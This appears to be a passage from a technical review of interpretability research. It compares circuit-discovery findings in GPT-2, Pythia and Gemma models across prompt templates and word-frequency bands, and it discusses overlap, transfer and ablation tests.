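In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Rohr, Tassis and Crovella found differences between IOI prompts with another method, ACC++. For a head that attends to a particular word, ACC++ looks for the earlier components that caused it to do so and identifies the direction in the residual stream along which each component sent its signal. They applied it to 3,000 prompts, 100 for each combination of 15 wordings and two name orders, and kept those that the model answered correctly.

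In GPT-2 small, the circuits split cleanly by whether the correct name came first or second in the opening clause. In Pythia-160M, they grouped mainly by wording. In Gemma-2 2B, they did not divide sharply by either name order or wording.

Head 9.9, one of GPT-2 small's name movers, appears in the typical circuit for both name orders but receives different signals in each. When the correct name comes second, the signals mark it as the second item in a pair. That cue would point to the wrong name if the correct one came first, and in that case the signals reflect more general cues about repeated structure. A language model wrote these descriptions, and Franco and colleagues call them suggestive. But they measured the difference between the signals directly, as a negative cosine similarity, so it doesn't depend on the descriptions.

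Head 3.2 in one name order and head 4.7 in the other receive closely matching signals, which suggests that different heads can also do the same job.

A finding of necessity can depend on what the researcher ablates. Ablating all of head 9.9 could cause a drop with both name orders, while ablating one of its incoming edges could cause a drop with only one order. The groups also became easier to separate as Franco and colleagues described the circuits in more detail, first by components, then by edges, and finally by edges and directions.

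Studies that compare only heads may therefore find more sharing between prompts. *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (2026) compared prompts that describe a task, such as naming a country's capital, with prompts that only give examples of it. On average, 73% of the heads that the paper links to a task were the same for both kinds of prompt, and they produced the same outputs.

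Wu and colleagues also tested whether training a model with very few non-zero weights would force it to use one circuit for all templates. They used the models from *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* on two coding tasks. In one, the model must close a string with the right kind of quotation mark, and in the other it must continue correctly after "else" or "elif". The table gives the mean Jaccard index between circuits for different templates. Each circuit contains about 5.2% of the model's edges.

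| Model | Quotation marks | "else" and "elif" |
|---|---|---|
| Dense | 0.37 | 0.39 |
| Sparse, with similar loss | 0.31 | 0.39 |
| Sparsest | 0.34 | 0.45 |

The overlap was no higher in the sparse models than in a dense model of similar quality. It rose as the sparse models became sparser, but so did the overlap between circuits for the two different tasks, so the sparsest models may just reuse more of their components across tasks. Even an index of 0.31 means that two circuits of equal size share nearly half their edges, so these templates are much less distinct than the two groups in GPT-2 small.

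Wu and colleagues conclude that it may be hard to find one circuit that explains a whole task, because people can phrase a task in countless ways. The conference abstract of *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* calls it impossible. The evidence doesn't support that stronger claim, since the subject-verb dataset has 30 templates but the circuits fell into only two groups. A model may therefore need far fewer circuits than there are phrasings.

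### Different circuits that do the same work

According to Bayat Makou and colleagues, the overlap between two circuits is a poor guide to whether the circuits work differently. They kept the prompt template fixed and varied only how common the words were. Each prompt in their copying task contains five words, a target word, ten distracting words and then the first five words again, and the model must produce the target. They used three datasets for each of five conditions (four frequency bands and a mixed control) and found a circuit for each dataset in each of five Pythia models, which gave 75 circuits.

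Circuits from the same band overlapped slightly more than circuits from different bands. The difference was small but statistically reliable in every model, so it could be evidence that the models process rare and common words differently.

To test this, they added the edges that appeared in only one condition to the edges common to all five. Specialised edges should have helped mainly with the condition they came from. The last column shows the average gain in accuracy on other conditions as a share of the gain on the edges' own condition.

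| Model | Overlap within a band | Overlap between bands | Gain that transfers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70m | 0.80 | 0.76 | 81% |
| Pythia-160m | 0.59 | 0.56 | 93% |
| Pythia-410m | 0.45 | 0.43 | 96% |
| Pythia-1b | 0.48 | 0.47 | 94% |
| Pythia-1.4b | 0.39 | 0.37 | 97% |

The overlap was lowest in the largest model, but almost all of the gain transferred. Adding the same number of random edges raised accuracy by only 1 to 3 percentage points. This fits the earlier result that a shared core of edges found in at least three conditions recovers nearly all of a circuit's accuracy in the four larger models.

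Whole circuits were not always interchangeable, however. In Pythia-1.4b, circuits from the two rarer bands did as well on common words as the common-word circuits. Circuits from the two more common bands reached only 72% on rare words, compared with about 83% for the rare-word circuits. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this difference to size, because the rare-word circuits were larger and tended to include the edges the others used. That is plausible, but it means some of the smaller circuits lacked edges that help with rare words.

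They also replaced the residual stream at the last position of one prompt with its value from a prompt in another frequency band, and checked whether the model then gave the second prompt's answer. In the four larger models it did so at least 94% of the time, and swaps within a band worked no better than swaps between bands.

This test is weaker evidence about the mechanism than it seems. It worked best in late layers, including the last layer in two of these four models. By then the residual stream may already contain the answer, and two different mechanisms could store their answers in the same form.

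A stronger reason to trust the negative result is that the same procedure detected different mechanisms when they were known to exist. Bayat Makou and colleagues trained ten small transformers to follow two rules: copy a word from the prompt when given one cue, and ignore the prompt and use a memorised table when given another. Seven models learned both rules. In six of these, ablating attention heads damaged only copying and ablating MLP layers damaged only table use, which confirmed that the rules relied on different components.

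In all six models, the circuit search and transfer tests found the difference. Circuits for the same rule had an overlap of 0.79, and each was almost as accurate on another dataset for that rule as on its own. Circuits for different rules had an overlap of 0.21, not far above the 0.14 expected from their sizes alone. Edges specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other. But the two rules used largely separate parts of the model, so this control doesn't show that the tests would detect a partial difference, such as a change in one step of an otherwise shared mechanism.

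The transfer test can also miss small effects. It had an 80% chance of detecting an advantage for a circuit's own condition only if that advantage was at least 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points, depending on the model. These minimums may be too low, because the calculation treats 15 comparisons per model as independent although they come from only three sets of data.

### How far the findings conflict

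The two sets of findings are compatible if a model treats word frequency and sentence structure differently. Copying a rare word requires the same steps as copying a common one, but finding a noun several words back takes one more step than using the last word.

Subject-verb agreement is the closest comparison, because Wu and colleagues and Bayat Makou and colleagues both studied it in Pythia-160M. Wu and colleagues varied the template and found that the circuits differed. Bayat Makou and colleagues used one sentence structure and varied the frequency of the nouns. Circuits from different frequency bands overlapped about as much (0.69) as circuits from the same band (0.71), and 99% of the gain from band-specific edges transferred to other bands. Pythia-410m was the only one of the five models in which circuits did significantly better on their own band, by 1.9 percentage points.

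Low overlap is the main evidence that templates use different mechanisms, but Bayat Makou and colleagues showed that circuits with low overlap can work equally well. However, the difference in overlap between their frequency bands was at most 0.03, while the circuits for the two groups of subject-verb templates had almost no overlap. The difference between the template groups is therefore hard to dismiss as noise, although a model could still have two equivalent routes and consistently use a different one for each group.

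Wu and colleagues report one transfer test between templates. They found a circuit on the "senators" prompt and ran it on the "teachers" prompt, where the score fell from the model's 0.120 to −0.224, meaning the circuit favoured the wrong verb form. They interpret this as the circuit pushing the model in the opposite direction from the one intended.

A simpler explanation for the negative score is that every edge outside the circuit kept its value from the corrupted prompt, which calls for the other verb form, so even a circuit that did nothing would score below zero. The "teachers" circuit did much better on the "senators" prompt, scoring 0.257 compared with 0.336 for that prompt's own circuit. This suggests that the two circuits have something in common despite an overlap of only 0.13, but one pair of prompts isn't enough to settle the question.

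Bayat Makou and colleagues removed the ten distracting words from their prompts. In Pythia-160M, the circuits for the long and short prompts had an overlap of 0.54. The long-prompt circuit was more accurate on both kinds of prompt, and on the short prompts it scored 89% while the short-prompt circuit scored 83%. The difference between the circuits therefore looks more like one of quality than of specialisation. However, removing the words was only a mild change to the prompts' structure, because the rule for finding the answer stayed the same.

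Transfer tests also can't rule out the kind of difference that Franco and colleagues describe. When a circuit is run on a new prompt, each edge carries whatever it normally carries on that prompt. A circuit can therefore transfer perfectly even if head 9.9 receives a different signal in each template. Perfect transfer shows only that the same edges are enough for both templates. Bayat Makou and colleagues accordingly limit their conclusion to edges and make no claim about token positions or features within a component.

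### Needed in a circuit but not in the model

If several circuits can perform the same task, an edge can be necessary to one circuit but not to the whole model. Removing an edge when everything outside the circuit is already ablated tests only whether that circuit depends on the edge, since the intact model may be able to perform the task through another circuit.

Such edges seem to be common. In the four larger models that Bayat Makou and colleagues studied, 52–79% of edges were missing from at least one of three equally accurate circuits for the same kind of prompt. But removing a whole circuit from the model reduced accuracy to zero in 69 of 75 cases and to at most 0.44% in the others. The models therefore seem to have had no complete alternative outside any of these circuits. A model's routes probably share some essential edges and differ in others.

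*All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) proves that circuits with little overlap can all be faithful to the same behaviour. The number of possible circuits grows so quickly with a model's size that different sets of edges inevitably add up to nearly the same output. If the right answer leads by a large enough margin, those sets give the same prediction.

To find out whether a model needs an edge, a researcher has to ablate that edge in the intact model, because a faithful circuit can leave out an edge that the model needs. Suppose that one edge adds 0.5 logits to the right answer and another takes away 0.5. A circuit that leaves out both has the same logit difference as the model, but ablating only the first edge in the model lowers the logit difference by 0.5.

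*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested every subset of selected groups of neurons in language models from three families. Alternative circuits were common when the model's confidence in its answer was low, and less common when it was high. A component that is necessary on high-confidence prompts could therefore be dispensable on low-confidence ones, even if the task and template are the same.

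### Transfer and ablation tests

Researchers could test whether two templates, A and B, use different mechanisms by searching for circuits several times on each. They could then identify the edges that recur for A but not for B, and the other way round. The two explanations predict different results:

| Test | Same mechanism or interchangeable routes | Different mechanisms |
|---|---|---|
| Run A's circuit alone on B | Does about as well as B's own circuit | Does much worse |
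| Ablate the A-only edges in the full model | Similar drops on A and B, possibly near zero | A large drop on A and little on B |
| Ablate the A-only and B-only edges together | If the routes can replace each other, drops much larger than from either set alone | A drop on A similar to that from ablating the A-only edges |

The circuits should be the same size, because a larger circuit can transfer better just because it includes more edges. Repeating the search on the same template would show how much performance varies through noise. The comparison should also use more than one kind of ablation, since Bayat Makou and colleagues found a small advantage for band-specific edges that was statistically significant only under resampling. They say that ablating several circuits together is still needed to show whether a model contains independent routes.

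Swapping signals between prompts would test for differences that transfer cannot detect. For head 9.9, a researcher could take the signal from a prompt where the right name comes second and insert it into one where the right name comes first. The head should then attend to the wrong name if the signal encodes "second item", and to the right name if it encodes "the name that appears only once".

Templates may also be the wrong way to divide prompts, because several templates can share a mechanism and prompts from one template can use different mechanisms. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) groups prompts by their edge scores and finds a circuit for each group. According to the paper, this assumes that the scores reflect the mechanism, and the result depends on choices such as the number of groups. Clustering could also separate prompts whose circuits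 are interchangeable, so its groups need the same transfer and ablation tests as templates.
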